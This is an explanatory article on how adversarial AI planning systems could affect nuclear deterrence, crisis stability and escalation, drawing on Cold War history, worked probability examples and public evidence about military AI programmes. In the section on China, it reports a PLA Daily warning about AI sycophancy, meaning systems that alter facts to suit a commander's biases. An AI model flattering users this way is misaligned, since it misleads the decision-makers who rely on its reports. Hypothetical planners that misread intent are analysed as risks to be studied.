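# How Rival AI Planning Systems Affect Nuclear Deterrence and Stability

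## Deterrence, strategic stability and AI planners

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Nuclear-armed states have relied on it since the 1950s, and for most of that time officers and civilian analysts drew up the war plans and guessed how the enemy would respond. Armed forces now give part of that work to artificial intelligence. An AI planner, or adversarial planning system, is an AI system that proposes courses of action against an adversary and simulates the adversary's likely replies. There is no public record of a nuclear crisis between rivals that both used such systems, so analysts have to estimate their effect on the risk of nuclear war from theory that predates them, Cold War history, wargames and hypothetical scenarios.

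### Weapons that survive an attack

The central disagreement already appeared in two American books published in 1946, as Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson's essay collection *Strategic Stability* (2013). Bernard Brodie expected atomic bombs to be dropped on cities and thought no victory would be worth the retaliation. William Borden expected each side to target the other's bombs and bombers, and to win by destroying the enemy's ability to retaliate. Strategists now call attacks on an adversary's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them "counterforce". Brodie's threat of retaliation works only if enough weapons survive a counterforce attack.

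Second-strike capability, the ability of nuclear forces to survive a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage, is therefore important. A demanding version of the idea in Air & Space Forces Magazine requires a force that can answer even a well-coordinated surprise attack, since no one should count on the enemy making mistakes. Retaliation also requires someone to order it and a way to transmit the order. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) provides both through the people, sensors, links and procedures a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces.

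A large arsenal does not guarantee any of this. In 1951 the United States had 428 atomic weapons to the Soviet Union's 25, and officials in Washington still feared a surprise attack. In 1957 a government panel, the Gaither Committee, concluded that the American retaliatory force was not certain to survive an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling, who recounts this history in the foreword to the same collection, credits Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) with persuading people that the balance between the two powers was far less stable than it looked.

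Suppose two states each have missiles that the other could destroy on the ground. Each would lose less by firing first than by waiting, and each knows the other is in the same position. Even a government that does not want war must then worry that its opponent is about to fire out of fear, and its own preparations give the opponent the same worry. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in 1960. A state is therefore safer when its enemy's weapons are safe too. Senators once asked Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, why he was pleased that the Soviets were building forces that the United States could not destroy. He answered that the Soviets would never consider attacking unless they believed themselves open to attack. By then the United States was replacing its Atlas and Titan missiles, which could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile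 took to arrive, with quick-firing missiles in hardened silos and on submarines.

This old argument applies to AI used for surveillance as well as for planning. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that software able to find submarines or mobile launchers reliably would weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate, which would strengthen the case for striking early.

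### What counts as stable

Schelling and others borrowed the word "stability" from physics, where a system in stable equilibrium returns to it after a disturbance. Strategic stability, in its narrow sense, means that no state has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first during a confrontation (crisis stability) or to race to enlarge or improve its arsenal over the years (arms-race stability).

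James Acton, in a chapter of the collection, argues that both temptations come from the same fear, which leads to different actions over different periods. A state that thinks its forces could be destroyed in a crisis may fire within minutes. It may raise its alert level within hours or days, as China did in October 1969, when the defence minister Lin Biao expected a Soviet nuclear attack during a border conflict. Over months, it may move weapons it already has. Acton suggests that Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike. Over years, a state that fears for its forces builds more weapons.

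Critics of strategic stability object that countries go to war over politics and that the hardness of missile silos matters very little. Acton agrees, but claims only that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, nobody should feel pressed to use nuclear weapons out of fear that the other side is about to. This defence seems sound, though it leaves stability as one goal among several. Some American strategists want adversaries to worry about a disarming strike because they think this discourages them from starting a conventional war or making nuclear threats. These strategists accept that the worry also adds some pressure to pre-empt. A state that holds this view will presumably not instruct its AI planner to avoid threatening the enemy's missiles.

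Governments also disagree about what the term covers. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START arms-control talks, found that people used it for the narrow condition, for the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers, and for peaceful relations across a region or the world. The *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* of 1990 kept close to the narrow sense, tying stability to survivable forces and to removing the incentive for a first strike. American documents have mostly used the term in that sense since.

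*Stability by Any Other Name* (McDowell, 2025) compares Russian doctrines and finds that the 2010 Military Doctrine listed attempts to destabilise states and regions alongside attempts to undermine strategic stability. McDowell thinks the mention of destabilisation probably refers to the popular uprisings in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. The 2014 version often used "global and regional stability" instead of "strategic stability" and added hostile uses of information technology to the list of dangers. In a joint statement of 8 May 2025, which appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note Verbale dated 15 May 2025*, China and Russia listed concerns including the growth of alliances near other nuclear powers' borders, American missile defence, weapons in space and the submarine partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Some Chinese scholars doubt that the classic concept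 of strategic stability fits relations between China and the United States, because the two are so unequal in power.

Rivals also define deterrence differently. Russian doctrine describes "strategic deterrence" as a continuous activity in peace and war that combines force with other measures. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that AI systems built on different ideas of deterrence will misread one another's moves. The argument rests on doctrine and official statements, with no data from working systems, but the mechanism is plausible. Developers of an AI planner must decide which events count as threats to the nuclear balance. A new naval base for an ally might not count under a narrower definition of deterrence but might rank near the top under Moscow's.

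### The escalation ladder

Strategists describe a worsening conflict as an escalation ladder, an ordered series of steps from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. Herman Kahn's 1965 version had 44 rungs, more than half of which involved some use of nuclear weapons. The ladder is a useful image but slightly misleading, because it implies that each step is deliberate, while conflicts also escalate without anyone choosing it. Strategists therefore classify escalation by what the actor intended.

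Deliberate escalation is a step that the side taking it knows is escalatory. In 1917 Germany began sinking merchant ships without restriction, hoping to cripple the British war economy and accepting the risk that neutral countries would join its enemies. Inadvertent escalation results from a deliberate act that the side taking it did not expect the other side to see as escalatory. In the autumn of 1950 United Nations forces under American command advanced into North Korea after officials had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Chinese leaders found the advance intolerable and sent in their army. Accidental escalation begins with an act that nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London in error. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities for months.

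Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation need different remedies. A threat can stop a government that is considering deliberate escalation, but not one that sees no danger in what it is doing. That government needs information about what the other side fears. Preventing accidents requires training, discipline and reliable equipment. Zatsepina identifies ways AI can contribute to all three kinds of escalation. Bad data can cause accidents, and an AI recommendation can push a leader towards deliberate escalation. Zatsepina concentrates on the inadvertent escalation that results when software working as intended misinterprets an adversary's signals, and treats it as a distinct and pressing risk.

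Some scholars think the fear of accidental war is overdone. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that wars have rarely broken out without leaders' authorisation. This is a fair warning against stories in which machines start a war by accident, but it applies less to concerns about AI planners, whose purpose is to shape what leaders authorise. Bad forecasts can lead to authorised decisions, as in Korea, where American leaders approved the advance after wrongly predicting China's response.

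### What an AI planner does

Two invented nuclear powers, North and South, are in a standoff over an island. North carries its missiles on trucks, which are parked in one garrison. North's AI planner first takes in intelligence, such as satellite images, intercepted radio traffic and reports on South's bombers. From this and the record of past crises and exercises, it builds a model of South that estimates how likely South is to make each possible reply to each possible move. It then generates courses of action, including leaving the trucks where they are and dispersing them into the forests. For each one, it simulates South's response, which might be to hold steady or to put its own forces on alert. Finally, it ranks the options and passes the list to a human.

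A simple sum can produce the ranking. For each option *a*, the planner multiplies the value *V* of every outcome by the probability *P* of the reply *r* that leads to it, and adds the results:

score(*a*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *a*) × *V*(*a*, *r*)

Suppose North's officers assign a value of 0 to leaving the trucks where they are. Dispersal is worth 5 if South holds steady, because the missiles are then harder to destroy, and −10 if South goes on alert, because the confrontation has escalated. South's record suggests that it would go on alert one time in five. Dispersal therefore scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2, and the system ranks it first. Real systems may hide this arithmetic or skip it. A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can reason and plan in text, may rank options without stating any probabilities. The ranking still depends on a guess about how the enemy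 will respond and a judgement about how much each outcome is worth.

Planners can easily misjudge whether an adversary will see an attack as an escalation. In 1995, NATO's air planners chose cruise missiles for one target in Bosnia for purely practical reasons, but Serbian leaders saw the campaign's first use of these missiles as a major escalation. An AI planner that considered only hits and losses would make the same choice every time.

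AI has uses around nuclear forces besides planning, and public debate often conflates them. American doctrine, as Shanahan sets it out, divides nuclear command and control into force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. An AI planner belongs to planning. Early-warning software belongs to situation monitoring. It is used to detect whether an attack is under way, and its characteristic failure is the false alarm. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 journal roundtable, retells a case from the Cuban Missile Crisis in which a bear at a base in Minnesota set off alerts across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for war sounded by mistake, and an officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets themselves. Automated launch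 would carry out a nuclear strike without a human order, so it covers both decision-making and force direction. An AI planner only produces a ranked list, which a person can reject.

Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, grows under time pressure and stress, so a person may not be able to judge an AI planner's advice freely in a crisis. An AI planner also need not be part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to influence a nuclear decision. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, but thought its use in neighbouring systems all but certain. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is more focused on using AI for planning and intelligence analysis than for nuclear operations. When the American and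 Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, they ruled out automated launch but did not restrict advice from AI planners.

### When the adversary has a planner too

Many of the feared effects of AI planners are one-sided, meaning they can occur when only one country has a planner. A doctored satellite image can mislead North's system, and North's president can trust the list too much, whether South relies on software or human staff. The harder question is which effects appear only when the adversary also has a planner. The test is to replace the adversary's system with human staff and see whether the effect disappears.

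Published scenarios seldom allow that test. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagines a "flash war" in 2030 that starts when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese unmanned vessel. Chinese command software recommends a series of countermeasures, Taiwanese systems treat these as aggression, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. Because the scenario is fiction, it can show a path to war but not how likely that path is. It also mixes the effects of planning software with those of automation, since Taiwan's coastal missile batteries deploy automatically. Johnson compares the scenario with traditional incidents, but not with a case in which only one side has the software.

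The comparison case is a one-sided version of the North and South example, in which only North has an AI planner and South relies on its human staff. North disperses its trucks on its planner's advice. South's analysts see the trucks in that morning's images, a colonel remembers that North did the same in an exercise last spring, and the foreign minister calls North to ask about it. South holds steady, as its record suggested it would do four times in five.

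Now suppose South also has a planner and North makes the same move. Images of the dispersal reach South's system within minutes. Its builders trained it on exercises in which dispersal usually came before an attack, and it recommends an alert in six cases out of ten. South's president follows the recommendation. The true score for dispersal is now 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−10) = −4. Dispersal is worse than doing nothing once the chance of an alert passes one in three, but North's planner still gives it a score of 2 because its data predate South's planner.

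When South goes on alert, North's planner treats the alert as new intelligence. In its model, a peaceful South rarely goes on alert, so the planner raises its estimate that South is preparing to attack and ranks harsher options higher. With a human staff on the other side, this feedback loop passed through officers' memories and phone calls. With two planners, the only people left in the loop are those who approve the recommendations. North could try to correct its model by including South's planner, but it would then have to account for that planner's own model of North's planner.

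The second machine might also reduce tensions. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that AI could help leaders distinguish real signals from noise in a crisis. If South's system had the spring exercise in its data and recommended an alert only one time in ten, dispersal would score 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 3.5. North's missiles would be safer, and South would have reacted more calmly than its own officers usually do.

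## What nuclear-armed states are known to use

In the example of North and South, both countries had an AI planner. Whether real rivals have reached that point depends on what they use the software for. Scharre and Depp reported that nuclear operations are not the Pentagon's main use of AI. In June 2026, they told War on the Rocks that American forces had already used AI for planning and intelligence analysis in Iran. Nuclear work had continued, and they mentioned the cybersecurity of NC3 as one area of progress.

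Armed forces can use AI to plan conventional wars, to support nuclear forces, for example by helping to choose targets or detect an attack, and in principle to order a nuclear launch. Governments talk most readily about launch authority. By June 2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Most public evidence of AI planners concerns conventional war, and governments disclose much less about AI that supports nuclear forces.

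### The United States

One of the more detailed accounts of American officers planning with AI comes from Space Command, which runs military operations in space. Oxford (2026) reported in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* that more than 70 of the command's leaders spent four days in November 2025 working on its campaign order for 2026. Four teams used three AI tools. Staff gave the tools doctrine, manuals and other documents to work from and then checked the results, a process one organiser called "AI generated, human curated". Each team started from a different premise, such as Space Command supporting other commands or other commands supporting it, so that the exercise would produce many options.

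In December 2024 the Pentagon also announced four trials of advanced AI models covering 15 uses, including command and control, decision support and software development.

Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, plans to use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, told Congress in March 2025 (quoted in Saalman 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*). Cotton said the command needed data scientists and advanced platforms that could work at several levels of classification. He also said there was still a gap to bridge before AI entered the "nuclear systems architecture", so in early 2025 this was still largely an aim. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told a symposium in 2026 that the Pentagon was integrating AI while modernising NC3, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*.

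The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Cotton repeated that wording in 2025. Because the commitment covers "informing", a person must take part in preparing the advice, but an AI planner could still draft it. Chris McGuire, who worked on the subject at the White House, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people often misreport the policy as "no AI in NC3". He thinks AI has to be present throughout NC3, and would especially help early warning, as long as the president alone decides on use.

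### China

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read thousands of requests for proposals that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Military AI Wish List”* lists decision-support systems among the AI tools the PLA is seeking for every domain of war. The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but they do not prove that suppliers delivered anything or that it worked.

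Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) names several systems that exist in some form. War Skull, a wargaming system whose second generation dates from 2020, combines modular strategies to adapt to different adversaries, so it is close to an AI planner. Its value in real combat remains uncertain. Aiwu LLM+, from a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University, uses large language models for task planning. Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, supplied a strike system for a PLA exercise. The system dispatched drones, tracked targets and devised strike plans, and according to the company's video it did almost everything except give the order to fire.

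The most specific test result comes from the National University of Defence Technology, whose researchers built a "digital chief of staff" for battalions. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian account of a *South China Morning Post* report, describes a simulated beach landing in which the system competed with five officers who had served for 12 years on average. It detected that enemy reserves were missing from the picture and recommended sending scouts to find them. The command team acted 43 per cent faster with its help. The reported accuracy of above 90 per cent measures how well the system recalled important data while the enemy jammed communications, not whether its advice was good. The researchers admitted that the system works poorly with a new commander, because it has none of that commander's past decisions to learn from.

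Another Chinese team reported using DeepSeek, a Chinese large language model, to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The researchers said human planners would have needed 48 hours. Reuters could not verify these claims. Even if they are true, the speed is not evidence that the system correctly predicted how an enemy would respond in any of the scenarios.

Academic writing on nuclear crises also mentions StarSee, a Chinese system that integrates intelligence for commanders, but gives no date, unit or test for it. Recorded Future (2025) found a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military language model for intelligence analysis on intercepted signals, satellite images and reports from human sources. In May 2026 Chinese researchers presented AI agents that speed up satellite targeting (Kong, 2026, *China touts AI ‘brain’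 to speed up satellite targeting*).

The PLA has doubts about AI too. In June 2026 its newspaper, *PLA Daily*, warned of AI sycophancy, the habit of altering facts to suit the user's biases (Liu 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). An AI planner with this fault could repeat a general's own theory of the enemy as a forecast that seems independent. The newspaper has also promised for years that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks the promise may no longer hold.

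Evidence of AI in China's nuclear forces is much weaker. Saalman notes that official Chinese documents offer principles but few operational details. Saalman also reasons that AI would help the PLA's missile force sift warning data quickly, but this is an inference about what would be useful. China joined the United States in a 2024 statement on human control of nuclear launch decisions, but a Chinese white paper of November 2025 returned to a vaguer promise to keep "relevant weapons systems" under human control.

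### Russia, France and the United Kingdom

Little is public about Russian AI planners. The best-known Russian system in this debate is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly steer itself once deployed. Poseidon is a delivery system, so its autonomy is not evidence of how Russian staffs choose their plans. Dead Hand, the Soviet-built system for ordering retaliation, is not an AI planner either. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 mentions uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use, which is evidence of what Moscow fears but not of what software it runs.

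France has a documented AI planner, ANTICIPE, made by the defence company Thales. Academic writing on nuclear crises describes it as an aid that gives commanders timely advice. Desclaux (2019), in *AI in support of complex decision-making*, presented it as a project of universities and industry that combined assisted planning, analysis of the adversary's behaviour and a wargaming assistant, which are the main parts of an AI planner. Thales (2026) states that ANTICIPE recommends courses of action, and that a NATO exercise in October 2023 compared ten people using it with a headquarters of 1,000, but does not report who did better. The company lists cutting the decision cycle from 24 hours to minutes as a target, and it names no French unit that uses the system. This is good evidence that a French AI planner exists but weak evidence that French forces rely on one, and ANTICIPE has no documented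 link to French nuclear weapons.

France has also deployed language models from the French company Mistral across its armed forces. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* describes their immediate value as helping with staff work, such as summarising and translating orders and intelligence notes. Airbus (2026) has agreed with the firm Comand AI to offer armed forces AI-assisted planning tools, but so far this is only a plan to sell them.

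In Britain, Thales has supplied software, now in service, that flags unusual behaviour by ships and aircraft. Its British work closest to an AI planner is research for the Ministry of Defence on a program that models how forces behave and then searches for the best course of action. The reference project for that research is on fisheries patrols. Britain and France both adopted versions of the American promise on human control in 2022.

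### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

In July 2022, India's defence production department published a report on military AI that covers command systems, intelligence and autonomous weapons. Saalman found that the report does not contain the word "nuclear". Indian envoys to the United Nations have refused to discuss the subject with Saalman.

More is known about India's conventional operations. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) recounts that an Indian officer acknowledged using an AI targeting system during Operation Sindoor, the strikes on Pakistan in May 2025, and claimed that it was 94 per cent accurate. Nazir and Imtiaz point out that, at that rate, about one strike in 17 could be wrong. Different missile systems in the region can look alike to a sensor, so one of those strikes could hit a nuclear-capable launcher. However, a targeting system identifies targets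 and does not work out how Pakistan would respond. Pakistan has warned the UN General Assembly that AI in nuclear weapon systems could lead to miscalculation, but has published little about what its own forces use.

Nazir and Imtiaz say that all nine nuclear-armed states are building and deploying AI systems that shorten the time between detection and decision, which is more than the public record shows. Citing SIPRI, they also attribute to China the use of AI in warship management and of language models to evaluate threats, but Saalman's summary lists both under India. Mistakes like this spread easily between secondary accounts because few readers can check them against official sources.

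Israel used the AI systems Lavender and Gospel to generate targets in Gaza faster than analysts could check them independently. This is another example of targeting in a conventional war, and it is not evidence about Israel's undeclared nuclear forces. Outside analysts know almost nothing about how North Korea's leaders make decisions, so any account of the software those leaders use would be a guess.

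### What secrecy hides

Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control official at the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that how countries are integrating AI into their armed forces is "a well-kept secret". The United States appears to lead partly because it publishes more, so ranking states by public evidence would largely mean ranking them by openness.

The facts that would matter most in a crisis are not public. No government publishes the probabilities and values that its real systems use, which correspond to the figures in the example of North and South. Outsiders do not know whether a planner treats an attack on enemy missiles as an advantage or a danger, how often commanders reject its first choice, or whether its output reaches the head of state. The United States and China are both acquiring planning tools, and American forces have used theirs in war, but nobody outside the two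 governments can say whether either system models an opponent with its own planner.

Companies fill some of this gap with claims about their own products. Rhombus Power, an American firm, has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force for an AI platform for strategic decisions. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that its system made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. That figure means little without knowing how difficult the predictions were. A program that always predicted no change at a quiet base would almost always be right, but it would miss the rare change that mattered. Rhombus officials also say their system helped to calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by recognising that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation. This would be an important example of AI reducing nuclear risk, but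 it needs independent confirmation.

### Why conventional AI matters for nuclear risk

Most of the known systems have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argued for SIPRI in June 2025 that such systems can still add to nuclear risk. Conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment, which strategists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead.

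Suppose South's AI planner handles only conventional war, and South's officers ask it how to stop North's conventional missiles. The planner recommends destroying a communications centre that also carries orders to North's nuclear garrison. If South follows this advice, North's president loses contact with the nuclear forces and may conclude that a first strike has begun, even though South has made no nuclear decision.

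Chernavskikh and Palayer describe three ways in which AI outside nuclear systems can raise nuclear risk. One is that it can shorten the time leaders have to decide, which makes misjudgement more likely. This danger is greatest for Russia and the United States, which keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. China and India normally store warheads apart from their launchers, so there is more time to discover an error. However, faster analysis could also leave leaders more of the available time to think.

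AI can also bias the advice leaders receive, even when it does not recommend anything. Some systems predict events or propose actions, while others only describe a situation, but even a map that marks North's trucks in red encourages a particular conclusion. Chernavskikh and Palayer think AI is good at puzzles, where the data contain the answer, and poor at mysteries such as an enemy's resolve. Models have improved greatly since they wrote, but a better model does not supply missing evidence about what a leader intends. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue more broadly that a human can keep formal control of a launch after software has shaped everything that person knows about the crisis.

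The remaining danger is to second-strike capability. Like Shanahan, Chernavskikh and Palayer worry about software that finds hidden missiles and submarines, and they also worry about autonomous conventional weapons that could destroy them. They think large arsenals will probably remain survivable in the near term, because an attacker that finds its targets still needs enough weapons to destroy many hardened and scattered ones. They consider smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, more exposed.

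The argument is based on theory and past crises, with no measured case of conventional AI causing nuclear escalation. Each of the three dangers could arise even if only one side had the software.

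## Feedback and speed between rival planners

In the example of North and South, one side's dispersal and the other's alert formed a feedback loop because each planner treated the other side's precaution as a sign of attack. In the United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, Tshilidzi Marwala describes a similar cycle that starts with a forecast. One AI system puts the chance of aggression at 70 per cent, the state that runs it adopts a defensive posture, and the rival's system classifies that posture as a sign of imminent attack.

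North's planner can misread South's alert if it ignores how North's own moves affect South. Suppose the planner starts by putting the chance that South intends to attack at 1 per cent. A South that intended to attack would go on alert nine times in ten. In quiet times a peaceful South goes on alert one time in fifty, so an alert is 45 times as likely from an attacker, and the planner's estimate rises to 31 per cent. But North has just dispersed its trucks, and a peaceful South advised by a planner that treats dispersal as a bad sign would go on alert six times in ten. An alert is then only 1.5 times as likely from an attacker, and the correct estimate is 1.5 per cent.

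Builders can reduce this error by having the planner estimate how a peaceful South would probably respond to North's latest actions. The loop can continue even if the planner estimates this correctly, because a South on alert can attack faster than before, and North's officers may want to guard against that whatever they think South intends.

### Coupled alerts in the Cold War

The superpowers built a version of this loop long before AI planners existed. The political scientist Paul Bracken argued in his 1988 essay *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* that American and Soviet forces had in some respects merged into a single system. Each side's sensors detected the other's alerts almost at once. Commanders often could not tell what an alert meant, but the possible consequences were so serious that they had to take precautions, which the other side could then see as a threat. Bracken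 compared this to 1914, when one army's mobilisation set off others and everything worked as designed.

A small fault could also set off a large response within one country's system. In 1980 a 46-cent computer chip failed and produced a false warning of attack. About a hundred American B-52 bombers prepared for take-off, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post left its base in Hawaii. In peacetime the checks worked, and American commands dealt safely with some 1,500 false alarms between 1979 and 1982. Bracken was more worried about a full alert, because going on alert means removing some of those checks. According to The New York Review of Books, his 1983 book warned that the United States would find it technically difficult, if not impossible, to limit even an alert once it had begun.

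Real alerts have so far gone better than that. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and dispersed aircraft to show that it had noticed, and the submarines soon returned to their usual stations. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States put its forces on DEFCON 3, the middle of its five alert levels, after Leonid Brezhnev suggested that Soviet troops might intervene alone. Moscow did not respond with a nuclear alert, and the crisis eased.

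In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83 to rehearse its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the possibility that the exercise was cover for an attack.

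In all three cases, one side answered a move with a smaller move or with none. This is encouraging, but three episodes that ended well cannot show how often such restraint would fail. The restraint also depended on people who were free to do less than the situation seemed to demand. Bracken later extended this way of thinking to nine nuclear-armed countries in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2020), but two countries are enough to produce the feedback loop.

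### Johnson's case for "synthetic feedback loops"

James Johnson (2026), in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, argues that generative AI would make such feedback loops worse. Strategists distinguish forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, from foresight, which imagines possible futures so that a government is ready for surprises. Johnson uses "synthetic foresight" to mean AI-generated simulations of an enemy's intentions and of the paths a crisis might take. The fear is that leaders will mistake these simulations for forecasts. His argument rests on three mechanisms, each of which can be tested.

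One risk is that a planner generates scenarios ending in nuclear use day after day, until officers treat them as ordinary and write them into plans. Johnson observes that human analysts have tended to play down improbable disasters, because such predictions usually fail and embarrass whoever made them. The psychology is plausible, but strategists were already planning around nuclear use before they had such software, and most rungs of Herman Kahn's escalation ladder involved it. Rehearsing a catastrophe can also help a government avoid it. Researchers could test the premise by having one group of officers spend a week with simulated nuclear exchanges, then giving that group and a second one the same crisis and comparing their estimates of the odds of war.

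An AI system can also misattribute intent by turning an ambiguous act into a confident label. In 2025 Iran answered American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar in a way that avoided casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but Johnson suggests that an AI system might have classified the attack simply as aggression. This is a guess about a hypothetical system, and a current language model with access to the news reports might well notice the restraint. The label's confidence is a stronger concern, because nuclear crises are so rare that nobody can check whether the events a planner rates as 80 per cent likely happen eight times in ten.

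People misjudge intent too. In November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American officials received four alarming reports in one night: unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise. Bracken recounts that General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared those warnings might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

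An AI planner could repeat this mistake with more precise figures. Suppose it starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack and treats each report as five times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. If it counts four reports as independent, it multiplies the odds by 625 and raises its estimate to 38 per cent. If the tension of the crisis produced all four, and together they deserve the weight of one report, the estimate should be about half of 1 per cent.

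The remaining mechanism, synthetic feedback loops, is the only one that needs two sides. Johnson illustrates it with a fictional crisis over Taiwan in 2028. An American system called Starfire estimates an 82 per cent chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. American forces raise their alert level and disperse aircraft. A Chinese system then estimates a 91 per cent chance of an American strike, China mobilises missile brigades, and Starfire raises its estimate to 95 per cent.

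The rise in Starfire's estimate from 82 to 95 per cent implies that the mobilisation is about four times more likely if China plans to strike than if it is frightened by the American dispersal. If it were equally likely in both cases, the estimate would have stayed at 82 per cent. The scenario assumes that factor of four without giving evidence for it. The scenario also depends on an admiral overruling a colonel's suggestion that the Chinese moves might be a drill. Johnson wrote the scenarios with the help of language models, including ChatGPT, and acknowledges criticism that such models favour stories of escalation. Like the flash war of 2030, the scenarios are fiction and cannot show how likely such a loop is.

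### A model of two reactions

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, put this kind of interaction into equations after studying the causes of the two world wars. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give the classic form:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of armament. Each level rises with the rival's, at rates *k* and *l*, and falls under the burden of its own cost, at rates *a* and *b*. The constants *g* and *h* stand for hostility that exists regardless of weapons. The levels settle only if *ab* is greater than *kl*, which Faria and Martynyuk describe as self-restraint outweighing mutual fear.

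A simpler version, counted in moves, suits a crisis. North's reaction coefficient, *r*A, is how many units North raises its readiness for each unit of increase it sees in South, and *r*B is the same for South. If North opens with a rise of 10, South responds with 10 × *r*B, and North then adds 10 × *r*A × *r*B. Each full exchange multiplies North's latest rise by *r*A × *r*B, so the rises shrink if this product is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Richardson's condition is the same, with *r*A = *k*/*a* and *r*B = *l*/*b*.

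Three invented pairs show the difference:

| *r*A | *r*B | Product | North's successive rises | North's eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 10, 6.4, 4.1, 2.6 … | 28 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 10, 12.1, 14.6, 17.7 … | no limit |
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 10, 8.8, 7.7, 6.8 … | 83 |

North's planner has the same coefficient, 1.1, in the last two rows, but alerts die out against one rival and grow without limit against the other. Stability therefore depends on both planners, and North's engineers cannot establish it by testing their own planner alone. They could test it against a simulated South, but the result would be only as good as their guess about *r*B, which South could change with a software update. North can leave a margin on its own by choosing a lower coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.5, alerts would die out against any rival whose coefficient was below 2.

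A crisis can still be dangerous when the product is below 1. The mixed pair settles only after North's readiness has risen by 83 units, more than eight times its opening move. If North's missiles became ready to launch at 60 units, that would happen on the tenth rise.

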